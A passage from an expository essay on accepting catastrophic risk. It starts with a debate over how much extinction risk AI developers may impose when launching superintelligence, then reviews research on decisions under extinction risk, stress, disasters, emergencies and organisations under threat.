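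Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but argues that its effects roughly cancel, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. His argument leaves out the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive is gone. Häggström, who is alive now, has that wish, so even a calculation restricted to existing people should include it if the aim is to respect what they want.

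### Who may accept the risk

The comparison with surgery is least convincing on consent. Patients decide for themselves whether to take the risk, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström observes that even the reckless taxi driver at the drawbridge asked his passengers before taking the risk.

Medical consent is hard to apply to a whole population. Most large technological projects would be impossible if every person could veto them, but without a veto, some people will face the danger without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

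Bostrom's own analysis makes this omission more serious. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If so, no single cutoff is right for everyone, and someone has to choose one. The heads of AI companies are a poor choice to make that decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that, given their past success in business, they are probably less averse to risk than the average person.

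Requiring consent counts against letting a single company decide, however carefully it has calculated its cutoff. But it would not always favour stopping, because a ban would also bind dying people who would gladly take the risk and have not been asked.

### One cutoff and many releases

Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks that before releasing a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot of deaths to risk for one product, though he hesitates to rely on averages when probabilities are so small.

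His warning about repeated releases applies to any such cutoff. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach 35 in less than two years.

Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in return for everything that AI might teach humanity, so the figure makes more sense as a limit on AI development as a whole than on a single release. Spread evenly over 35 releases, it would allow each about 0.06%. The exact allowance depends on how the risks of the releases are related. If all the models would fail for the same reason, surviving the early releases would be evidence that later ones are safer. But it would be poor evidence about a danger that appears only in much more capable models.

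The benefits don't justify the same risk each time. Suppose one release succeeds and raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. A second release that would raise it to 1,500 justifies a risk of at most 1 − 1,400/1,500, or about 7%, even for somebody who rightly accepted 97% the first time, because people now have far more to lose.

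## What people choose when the odds of disaster are stated

The cutoffs that Jones and Bostrom calculate describe how much risk people should accept, and they depend on assumptions about what people value. Psychologists usually study which risks people do accept by offering volunteers gambles with stated odds. The best-known account of the results is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

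### Gains, losses and the reference point

In expected utility theory, people care about how much they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people instead judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now or what they expected to have. A £500 bonus feels like a loss to someone who expected £1,000.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% preferred the certain sum. When the choice was between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% preferred the gamble, although it loses 200 more on average. This reversal, called the reflection effect, is the tendency to avoid risk when expecting to gain and to seek it when a loss is likely.

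People are also especially drawn to certainty, a tendency called the certainty effect. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances of winning by four, leaving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The relative odds were unchanged, but the 3,000 was no longer certain.

People also give very small probabilities too much weight. Most people asked preferred a one-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain 5, but would rather lose 5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. These preferences help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

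These findings have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and found the original pattern in 94% of the choices, though most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The reflection effect was the least reliable, appearing in 73% of the comparisons that tested it, while the other effects appeared in every country. But the switch between a certain 3,000 and a likely 4,000 also appeared in all 19 countries.

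### Why the theory gives conflicting predictions for extinction

A later version of prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, puts numbers on these tendencies. With their typical estimates, the badness of losing an amount x grows with x to the power 0.88, so losing twice as much feels less than twice as bad. A probability p of a loss counts as

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

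How bad a gamble feels is how bad the loss feels multiplied by this weight. Losing 4,000 feels 1.29 times as bad as losing 3,000, but an 80% chance counts as only 67%. An 80% chance of losing 4,000 therefore feels 0.86 times as bad as losing 3,000 for certain, which is why most people take the gamble.

The same formulas can compare a chance of losing everything with a guaranteed loss of the same average size. For example, they can compare a 5% chance of losing everything with a guaranteed loss of 5%.

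| Chance of losing everything | Weight it receives | Badness of the gamble (certain loss = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2.28 |
| 5% | 11% | 1.56 |
| 25% | 29% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.85 |

On these estimates, people would give up more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely catastrophe, but would risk a likely one rather than accept a sure loss. The switch comes when the probability of catastrophe is about 25%. Prospect theory therefore predicts that pessimists will take more risks, but for a different reason from the survival rule. The gamble in the table appeals to them because the alternative is a sure loss, even though gambling doesn't improve anyone's chances.

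This doesn't change the choice for the woman in the burning house, who can only live or die. A higher probability always gets a higher weight, so a 40% chance of death still feels worse than a 5% chance, and she should still jump. The theory can change the choice when there is an outcome in between, such as a costly halt to AI development that everybody survives.

Nobody knows whether estimates from small sums of money apply to extinction. If losing everything felt only a little worse than losing a lot, the predictions would change. With a square root in place of the power 0.88, a 5% chance of losing everything would feel half as bad as the certain loss, and people would take the gamble even when catastrophe was unlikely. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* that the extra weight on small probabilities should make people cautious about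 extinction, while the flattening of the curve for large losses should make them take more risk.

Other research on decisions is inconclusive. People give extreme events too much weight, which favours caution. But people who learn the odds from experience usually act as if rare events were even rarer, and nobody has experienced extinction. People also tend to consider one choice at a time and overlook the future gains they could lose, both of which favour boldness.

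### The Extinction Gambling Task

Maier and colleagues therefore designed a game in which volunteers could go "extinct". Players chose 100 times between two lotteries, and the instructions stated the odds of each. The safe lottery gave them a 50% chance of 1p and a 50% chance of nothing. The risky one gave them a 47.5% chance of 10p, a 47.5% chance of nothing and a 5% chance of extinction, after which they could earn no more.

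After 39 people were excluded for failing attention or comprehension checks, 157 players remained. Extinction stopped a player from earning any more. The 90 players in the Keep condition kept what they had already earned, while the 67 in the Lose condition lost it all. Extinct players still had to click through the remaining rounds, with a mushroom cloud shown in place of their piggy bank.

In the Keep condition, the best plan is to play safe at first and gamble later. A gamble pays 4.75p on average and a safe choice pays 0.5p, so gambling gains the player 4.25p on average but carries a 5% chance of losing all her future earnings. The gamble is worthwhile only if she expects to earn less than 85p in the remaining rounds, since 5% of 85p is 4.25p. She expects more than that until 44 rounds are left, so she should play safe for the first 56 rounds and gamble in every round after that. In the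 last round she has no future earnings to lose, so extinction is no worse than winning nothing.

This plan earns 113p on average, compared with 94p for gambling every time and 50p for never gambling. But it leaves a player only a 10% chance of avoiding extinction over 44 gambles. Maximising earnings and maximising survival are different aims in this game, as they are in Jones's models of economic growth.

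In the Lose condition, a player should instead begin with some gambles, because her piggy bank is empty and she has no past earnings to lose. As her savings grow, she risks more with each gamble, so she should become more careful. How soon depends on her luck. In the last round, she should gamble only if she has less than 85p. With the best strategy, 67% of players would survive, about the same as the chance of surviving eight gambles.

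| Condition | Survival with the best strategy | Observed survival | Risky choices at round 50 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10% | 23% | 47% |
| Lose | 67% | 57% | 10% |

Players understood the difference between the conditions, taking more risks as the Keep game went on and fewer as the Lose game went on. Maier and colleagues had not guessed the best strategy for the Lose game, which requires a computer to work out, and were surprised at how closely players followed it. The gap between 67% and 57% is small enough to be due to chance.

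They interpret the higher survival rate in the Keep condition as risk aversion. This is correct for the number of gambles but not for their timing. An ideal player would not yet be gambling at round 50, when nearly half of the actual choices were risky. Many players therefore gambled too early, when they had the most to lose, and too seldom near the end.

The follow-up paper, *Decision making under extinction risk*, reports three experiments with three kinds of extinction and near-extinction, and uses computer models to identify each player's strategy. Players again chose fairly good strategies, but with three weaknesses, each of which can lead a person to take too much risk. They chased losses, taking more risk to win back what they had lost through bad luck. They responded too little to the amount at stake, and they tended to neglect the future earnings they would lose through extinction.

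The game shows that people take more risks when they have less to lose, but not how they respond to a high baseline risk, because anyone who always plays safe is certain to survive. Suppose the Keep game had a baseline risk, a 5% chance in every round that the game ended whatever the player chose. Her expected future earnings would then never exceed 50p, so she should gamble from the first round. Gambling would not reduce the baseline risk, but she would have much less to lose because of that risk.

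Players also lost only about a pound if they went extinct, and they had 20 practice rounds to try out the game. People may behave very differently when their lives are at risk.

### When every option is dangerous

An earlier experiment did include a danger that players couldn't avoid. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and offered them two gambles. One paid better but carried a very small chance of losing all their points. For about half the participants, the other gamble was completely safe. For the rest, it also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, and that chance was fifteen times as high in the better-paying gamble.

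Participants slightly preferred a safe option when one was available, but strongly preferred the more dangerous option when both could lead to disaster. Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people notice whether a risk is present but hardly notice its size if it is very small, so when both options carry a risk, they treat the risks as equal and choose the larger prize.

For many participants this was a good choice, because Perfors and Van Dam had set the prizes so that the more dangerous option had the higher expected value for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points. But people with 7,000 points made much the same choices as people with 3,000, although they had more than twice as much to lose.

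In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, the chances of disaster were ten times as high, and the less dangerous option had a much higher expected value for everybody. When both options were dangerous, a small majority still chose the more dangerous one. They mistakenly treated an unavoidable risk of 1 in 1,000 as a reason to ignore an avoidable additional risk of 14 in 1,000.

Participants also chose a policy for 2,000 repetitions of the game. In the first experiment, a one-in-10,000 danger had an 18% chance of occurring at least once in 2,000 games, and a danger fifteen times as likely had a 95% chance. People became somewhat more cautious when they planned for the whole series. But in the second experiment, those who couldn't avoid danger showed no clear preference for the less dangerous option, although it would have left them about 2,600 points better off on average.

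Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a choice under a baseline risk that people can't avoid. But that baseline was at most about 1 in 1,000, so the experiment shows what happens when a risk rises from zero to slightly above zero, not from 10% to 50%. Players who lost everything in one game could also earn more points in the next, so a loss was only a setback. With at most 70 cents at stake, participants had little reason to think hard about fractions of a percent.

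### Spending too little on the greatest danger

People also have trouble deciding how to reduce large baseline risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 people to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent threats to humanity. Participants learned each disaster's probability and how much the money would reduce it, and had to maximise humanity's chance of surviving all three.

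Suppose that humanity has to survive two threats, with a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. The money could raise the first figure to 9% or the second to 80%. Because humanity has to survive both, the probabilities multiply. Spending on the first threat gives an overall chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%, while spending on the second gives 4% × 80%, or 3.2%. As with the revolver, the better choice is the one that raises the chance of survival by the larger proportion. Most people would probably choose the second threat, though, because 40 percentage points is much more than five.

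Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues measured this by fitting a simple formula both to the participants' choices and to the best possible ones. Participants responded only about a quarter as strongly as they should have to differences in the chance of survival, and about 80% as strongly as they should have to differences in how much the money could achieve.

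Rewording the problem made little difference. Participants did no better when it described chances of survival instead of disaster, or even when it stated how many times the full budget would multiply each chance. That last version confused many people, and Elga and colleagues excluded the 59% who failed a test question. The rest understood the numbers but still gave them too little weight.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a similar error in a game with real payments. Players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of extinction in each of 100 rounds, and could spend some of their earnings to halve the risk in that round. Halving a 10% risk costs the same as halving a 2.5% risk, but lowers the chance of extinction by four times as much. The first payment is therefore worth making at 10% risk if a player has at least 20 times its cost at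 stake, but at 2.5% risk the stake must be at least 80 times the cost. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and more of them went extinct than would have with perfect play.

Prospect theory would predict overspending on small risks. Together, the two studies suggest that people who believe a catastrophe is likely may take unnecessary chances and spend too little on reducing the danger. Neither study tested policymakers, and Elga and colleagues assumed for simplicity that each extra dollar achieves as much as the last, which is rarely true of real safety spending.

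### Refusing the bold option

Athletes and coaches often make the opposite mistake. In American football, a team that has just scored a touchdown can kick for one extra point, which usually succeeds, or try a harder play for two. If the team is still one point behind and time has run out, a successful kick ties the game and sends it into overtime, while the two-point play decides it immediately.

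Jesse Walker, Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and Richard Thaler found 47 such games in ten years of professional football. Chicago Booth's *Why we avoid sudden death situations* reports that 89% of the teams kicked for the tie. Yet two-point plays succeed about 48% of the time, while teams that go for the tie in the last three minutes win about 40% of their games. In basketball, teams trailing by two points near the end tried for a tie 71% of the time instead of attempting a harder three-point shot to win.

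The researchers call this sudden-death aversion, the tendency to avoid an option that could defeat you immediately, even when it offers the better chance of winning in the end. The woman in the casino would make the same mistake if she divided her £100 into £1 bets, because she could play for hours but would almost certainly lose.

The football figures alone are not conclusive, because the 48% comes from two-point plays at all stages of many games, and a coach may know that his own team is worse at them than most. But people showed the same preference in a card game where the researchers controlled the odds.

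They give two explanations. One is that people think about the immediate danger and ignore the later ones. The kicker's team, for example, avoids losing now but could still lose in overtime. The other is that an unnecessary risk feels more dangerous than a necessary one. People thought the same bold strategy was more likely to fail immediately when a safer one was available than when they had no alternative.

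The second explanation matters for judging risks under a bad baseline. The danger of jumping from a window is the same whether or not there is a fire, but the jump may seem less dangerous to someone who believes she has no choice. If so, a high q can distort people's estimates of a. People may exaggerate the danger of acting when they see a safe alternative and underestimate it when they see none.

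In both sudden-death aversion and Perfors and Van Dam's results, people pay too little attention to how large the risks are, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. People choose an option that seems to avoid disaster, even if it only postpones the danger, and may go for the larger prize when no option seems safe. Their choice may therefore depend more on whether they think a safe option exists than on whether they put the risk at 10% or 20%.

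### Seriously ill patients

Patients with a fatal disease have to make choices when their own lives are in danger, which laboratory games can't replicate. If the alternative is certain death, the survival rule favours any treatment that might work, such as harsh chemotherapy. The main drawback is that the treatment causes suffering and may spoil the patient's remaining good months, so someone who values those months highly could reasonably refuse.

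Prospect theory gives a reason to expect healthy people to find the same treatment less acceptable than patients do. Healthy people judge it from the reference point of good health, so the side effects look like a terrible loss. A patient has already lost good health and may see the treatment as a chance to get it back. But the patient may also be too hopeful, so being more willing to take risks wouldn't prove that the patient sees the choice more clearly.

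Some patients may also have reason to gamble with the length of their lives. Suppose one drug gives everybody 18 more months of life. Another gives nine patients in ten six more months, but the tenth gets ten and a half years. Both drugs give 18 months on average, so a patient who is risk-averse about length of life should choose the first.

Prospect theory suggests that many patients would choose the second drug, because people take risks to avoid heavy losses, and 18 months is a heavy loss to someone who had expected another thirty years. A patient may also want to live long enough to reach a particular goal, as in the desperation threshold model. A mother who wants to see her daughter finish school in five years can do so only with the second drug. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the daughter will finish in one year. The mother should then take the first drug, which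 is sure to give her enough time, but someone who only wants to avoid the certain loss might still gamble.

Under either explanation, healthy people may be poor judges of what they would accept if they were dying. A survey of healthy people about how much AI risk they would accept in return for medical progress could therefore underestimate how much sick people would accept.

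## How people and organisations decide in emergencies

People in a burning building may have a few minutes to decide and have to guess the odds, while patients considering a dangerous treatment usually have days or weeks and can get the odds from a doctor. The research behind the common assumption that real danger makes people bolder mixes up four things: acute stress, time pressure, thoughts of death, and having lived through a disaster. A person can experience any one of them without the others. A chess player with ten seconds left is short of time but safe, and a flood survivor who answers a survey a year later has lived through a disaster but has plenty of time.

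### Acute stress

Researchers can't put volunteers in real emergencies, so many use the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers do a mock job interview and then mental arithmetic in front of other people. Others ask volunteers to hold a hand in very cold water. The volunteers then choose between safer and riskier options, usually for small sums of money.

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 laboratory studies with about 1,800 participants in total. On average, stress pushed choices towards risk and quick rewards by 0.17 standard deviations. If that were all risk-taking, a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress made no difference. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in games where taking risks was a losing strategy, and practically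 zero in the others. Stress may therefore make people play worse without making them like risk any more.

Mistakes can also look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious woman prefers to gamble in two of ten choices, but stress makes her pick the option she doesn't prefer a fifth of the time. She will gamble 3.2 times on average and look bolder than she is. A bold man who prefers to gamble in eight of the ten and makes mistakes at the same rate will gamble 6.8 times on average and look more cautious than he is.

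In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) designed an experiment that could separate mistakes from preferences. Their 194 participants repeatedly chose between two coin tosses, one of which became more attractive with each choice. Anyone who switched to that toss and later switched back had probably made a mistake. Stress had no significant effect on attitudes to risk. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, but it would probably have missed one as small as 0.17.

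Parslow and Rose also list 16 earlier experiments with similar methods. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some participants or conditions, three found more caution, and three found both. Most had fewer than 100 participants, and only two took any account of mistakes. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two separate days and found no effect.

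Studies that compare men and women disagree about how stress affects risk-taking. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* cites several studies in which stress made men bolder and women more careful, others in which it made only men more careful, and others with no difference between the sexes. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose the risky option less often after stress. But the safe option always paid out, so it also took less thought, and tired or distracted people might have chosen it for that reason.

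Fear has a more consistent effect than stress. Across 68 samples with 9,544 participants, more fearful people made fewer risky decisions and gave higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. That accounts for about 5% of the differences between people, and the results varied a lot. The effect was larger in the samples of patients with anxiety disorders, so the average may overstate how much fear affects most people.

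### Time pressure

*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences* (Belli et al., 2024) collected 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 participants. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. These percentages count only the direction of each effect, so they don't show how large the average effect was.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in study design. Time pressure led to less risk-taking when participants read the odds than when they learned them from experience. It also led to less risk-taking with losses than with gains, the reverse of what prospect theory might suggest. But Belli and colleagues found that hurried people took more risk to avoid losses in countries such as India, where many people worry about basic security, and less in countries such as the United States.

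*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports different results from an unusually large set of experiments. About 1,700 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States chose between a certain sum and a 50% chance of a larger one. Half of the choices involved gains and half involved losses. Some participants had to answer within seven seconds, while others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering.

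| | Gambled when hurried | Gambled when made to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between gains | 61% | 67% |
| Choices between losses | 53% | 46% |

Hurried people were therefore more cautious about gains and bolder about losses than those who had to wait, and the difference for losses appeared in all four experiments, including the American one. The compulsory wait, rather than the hurry, seems to have changed how people handled losses. One of the experiments included a third group who could take as long as they liked. When facing losses, this group gambled in 45% of the choices, the same as the hurried group, while those who had to wait gambled in 40%. Waiting probably saved them money, because in nearly all these choices the certain loss was no larger than the average loss from gambling.

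In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher and colleagues compared a four-second limit with no limit in two smaller experiments, with 176 and 95 participants. They report that time pressure made people more cautious about losses but did not affect choices between gains. Their comparison is closer to a real emergency because nobody is made to wait in one, but the samples were small and a four-second limit may produce many errors.

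Deadlines can also skew an experiment's results. If experimenters drop slow, careful people who run out of time, the remaining participants will look bold even if the deadline changed nobody's choices. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* argues that researchers throughout the field should take this problem seriously. It is minor in the study by Kirchler and colleagues, where hurried participants left only about 3% to 6% of the questions unanswered.

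### Reminders of death

In a third group of studies, researchers ask people to think about death and then offer them gambles. The best-known is *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards* (Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues, 2011), which bases its predictions on life history theory, an idea from biology about how living things divide their effort between growing and reproducing. An animal that is likely to die young does better to reproduce early than to spend years growing strong. By analogy, people who grew up poor might respond to danger by trying for large, immediate rewards.

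In the first experiment, 97 students read either an invented news article called "Dangerous Times Ahead", about rising violence in the United States, or a story about somebody looking for lost keys. In the second, 71 students chose seven times between a 50% chance of $800 and a guaranteed sum, the same questions that de Courson and colleagues later asked in euros. Students who had grown up poor gambled more after reading about violence, while those who had grown up rich gambled less. In the second experiment, this difference in reactions accounted for 17% of the variation in risk-taking, a very large effect for a newspaper article.

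Later researchers found much less. Pepper, Corby and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the result in Britain, using an article adapted for British readers, and failed each time. In 2025 Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker published a larger attempt with more than 1,000 American adults, aged about 40 on average. They registered their predictions and methods in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

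Researchers found that people from poorer homes took slightly more risk after reading about violence. But childhood poverty explained less than 1% of the differences in risk-taking, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *How does growing up poor influence financial decision-making* (2025). The gap between people from poor and rich homes was less than one extra gamble in seven choices, according to Dolan's *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking* (2025).

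The original experiments had also found that reminders of death made people from poor homes prefer money now to more money later. The replication found no such effect overall, though there was a hint of it among younger participants. This is the change that would make the most sense if the article had convinced people that they might die soon, because they might not live to collect a delayed payment. But someone who cares only about the average payment should prefer $100 tomorrow to $110 in 90 days only if they have more than a 9% chance of dying in between, and a newspaper article is unlikely to convince a healthy student that the risk is that high.

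Research on reminders of death has similar problems well beyond gambling. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies of how such reminders affect people's attitudes and behaviour, and concluded that some effects are real but many individual ones may be spurious. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants could not reproduce one of the classic results. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025) confirmed with 3,447 people in 11 countries that the reminders make people think about death. Their effect on behaviour is much less certain, and thinking about death for a few minutes is a poor substitute for being in danger.

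### After earthquakes, floods and wars

Disaster survivors have faced real danger, but researchers usually reach them months or years later. Baumann (2016) collected 58 studies of how various shocks changed people's attitudes to risk. People became more cautious in about half of the studies and bolder in a quarter, while the remaining quarter found no effect or mixed effects.

Even careful studies of similar events have conflicting results. Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change*, surveyed the same people before and after the Japanese earthquake of 2011. Men in the areas that shook hardest became more willing to take risks and gambled more, and the change was almost as large five years later. Women showed no such pattern. By contrast, Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences, Subjective Expectations*, found that people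 became more cautious for up to four years after a typhoon struck Vietnam in 2009. According to *The Impact of Climate Change on Risk Aversion and Mitigation Behavior*, floods in Germany lowered people's willingness to take risks by about 5%, and the effect was still detectable after five years.

Measured risk attitudes can depend on how long after a disaster people are surveyed. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes* summarises evidence that people who had fled Hurricane Katrina were more willing to take risks shortly afterwards but somewhat more cautious a year later. Age at the time of the disaster may also matter. Gavresi and Sintos (2025), in *Scarred by Nature*, found that people who experienced a natural disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 were more cautious later in life. Most studies of war also find more caution. *More than just a bad day* describes research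 in which people who had been children in heavily fought-over regions were still more cautious in old age.

Some survivors have good reason to become more cautious with money. A flood may convince them that another is likely, and economists have shown that an unavoidable danger to a person's wealth often makes other gambles less attractive. For example, somebody with £100 whose utility is the square root of her money should accept a coin toss that wins £12 or loses £10, because it raises her expected utility from 10 to 10.03. If she also faces a 50% chance of losing £80 to a flood, she should refuse the toss, because accepting it would lower her expected utility from 7.24 to 7.22. Losing £10 would reduce her utility more if the flood had left her with only £20.

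This may explain why, in an experiment in East Java, villagers living in places hit by a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were about 41% less likely to choose a risky option. A danger to wealth makes the last few pounds more valuable, whereas an unavoidable danger of death lowers the value of money in general.

The desperation threshold could explain why some survivors were bolder. Another suggestion is that disasters make people bolder in rich countries and more cautious in poor ones, but the findings from the German floods don't fit this pattern. Many studies also compare survivors with people who live elsewhere, and the two groups may have differed before the disaster or because some survivors moved away. The Japanese surveys are more convincing than most because they followed the same people, but they don't show how those people behaved during the earthquake.

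### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about their most difficult incidents. The researchers found signs of commanders comparing options at fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points they examined, although they had expected commanders to compare at least two options before acting.

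In Gary Klein's study of fire commanders, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type at about 80% of decision points and immediately thought of something to do. If there was time, he imagined how it would go. If he saw a problem, he adjusted the plan or considered another, and he acted on the first one he expected to work. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

A rescue in Klein's book *Sources of Power* shows the process. A semi-conscious woman was lying on the metal supports of a sign beneath a motorway bridge. The officer in charge thought of a rescue harness, but when he imagined fastening it, he saw that his men would have to move her dangerously. He rejected a second kind of harness for a similar reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, pictured his men sliding it under her and buckling it, and gave the order. He had overlooked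 that the belt was made for a burly firefighter and the woman was slim. She slipped out of it, and firefighters on a ladder below caught her.

In another case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everybody out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. He knew from experience what kitchen fires are like, so he noticed that this fire was different.

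Recognising the type of fire gave these commanders a quick way to estimate the baseline risk, and picturing the plan gave them one for the added risk. They were not being reckless or unusually brave. But the interviews took place after the events, when the commanders may have forgotten options they had briefly considered, and the interviews don't prove that the commanders chose well.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was far more sceptical of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted if the environment is regular enough that similar signs are usually followed by similar results, and if the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes if a dose was wrong, while a radiologist may never learn that a scan was misread. People who pick shares or predict politics may have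 decades of practice, but their environment is too irregular for them to learn much from it. People can feel equally sure whether or not they have learned anything, so their confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is reliable.

An experienced commander can therefore be dangerous in an unfamiliar emergency. Acting quickly usually saves lives, but the commander may see a pattern that isn't there and act on it just as quickly.

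### Why people leave late

Most people have no practice with emergencies. Researchers who study fires and disasters find slow reactions more often than the panic shown in films.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) describe an experiment in which they asked male students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups, but somebody did in only 38%. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it, although by the end it was hard to see across the room.

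The students who stayed told the experimenters that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had seen the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong. Their baseline risk seemed close to zero, so they stayed without deciding to accept the danger of a fire.

People also delay when the danger is obvious, even though a few minutes can determine whether they survive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center. On the lower floors of the north tower, half of the survivors took about three minutes or more to start leaving. Close to the impact, half took about five minutes or more. Many talked to colleagues, looked for information, helped others or collected their belongings. Some of this was useful, and people near the impact may have had more to deal with.

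This evidence is incomplete because researchers can interview only survivors. Panic does occur, but the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that headlong flight was rare and happened mainly when people thought their way out was closing but not yet closed. Officials who expect panic may delay a warning to keep people calm, which makes people lose even more time.

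### Companies in trouble

Two theories make opposite predictions about organisations under threat. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people and organisations under threat tend to narrow their attention and fall back on familiar routines, which they called threat rigidity. Managers listen to fewer sources of information, concentrate decisions at the top, enforce rules more strictly and cut costs. This can help if the threat is familiar. A shop that has survived several recessions may do well to repeat what worked last time, but running the shop more strictly will not bring back customers who have moved to the internet. Staw and colleagues based the theory on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, and did not test it on new data.

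The other theory predicts that failing companies take more risks. In the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963, managers compare results with a target, such as last year's profit or a rival's. If results fall short, they search for something new to do. According to prospect theory, people who see themselves as losing are also more willing to gamble. Owners with little left to lose may also take large risks in the hope of saving the company.

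March and Zur Shapira proposed a way to reconcile the two in *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992). In their model, how much risk managers take depends on whether they are thinking about a target or about survival. Managers thinking about a target they have missed take more risk the further they are below it, while those thinking about survival take less risk the closer they are to ruin.

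Suppose a company has £5 million, will close if it runs out of money, and has a target of £20 million. Its possible projects all break even on average but have different spreads. Managers who think about survival might accept a 2% chance of ruin, while managers who think about the target might want a 16% chance of reaching it. With a bell curve, they would choose as follows:

| Money left | Managers think about | Spread they choose | Chance of ending below zero |
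|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | survival | £2.5 million | 2% |
| £5 million | the target | £15 million | 37% |
| £2 million | survival | £1 million | 2% |
| £2 million | the target | £18 million | 46% |

When the company loses £3 million, the first group of managers becomes more careful and the second becomes bolder, though both read the same accounts. The careful managers have practically no chance of reaching £20 million.

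*Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) found that small Japanese shipbuilders expanded their factories less when performance was poor, while large ones either carried on as before or expanded more. This fits the model, because a small firm has less to fall back on, so a bad year is more likely to make its managers think about survival. But Audia and Greve inferred what managers were thinking about from the size of the firm. Without size or some other indicator of managers' focus, the model can explain almost any behaviour afterwards, since one can always say that a company that gambled was focused on its target and one that didn't was focused on survival.

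A threat can also lead companies to risk more money on a narrower set of ideas. In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert studied newspapers that saw the internet as a threat. They invested heavily in websites because they feared losing readers, but the same fear made them centralise control and experiment less, so many put a copy of the printed paper online.

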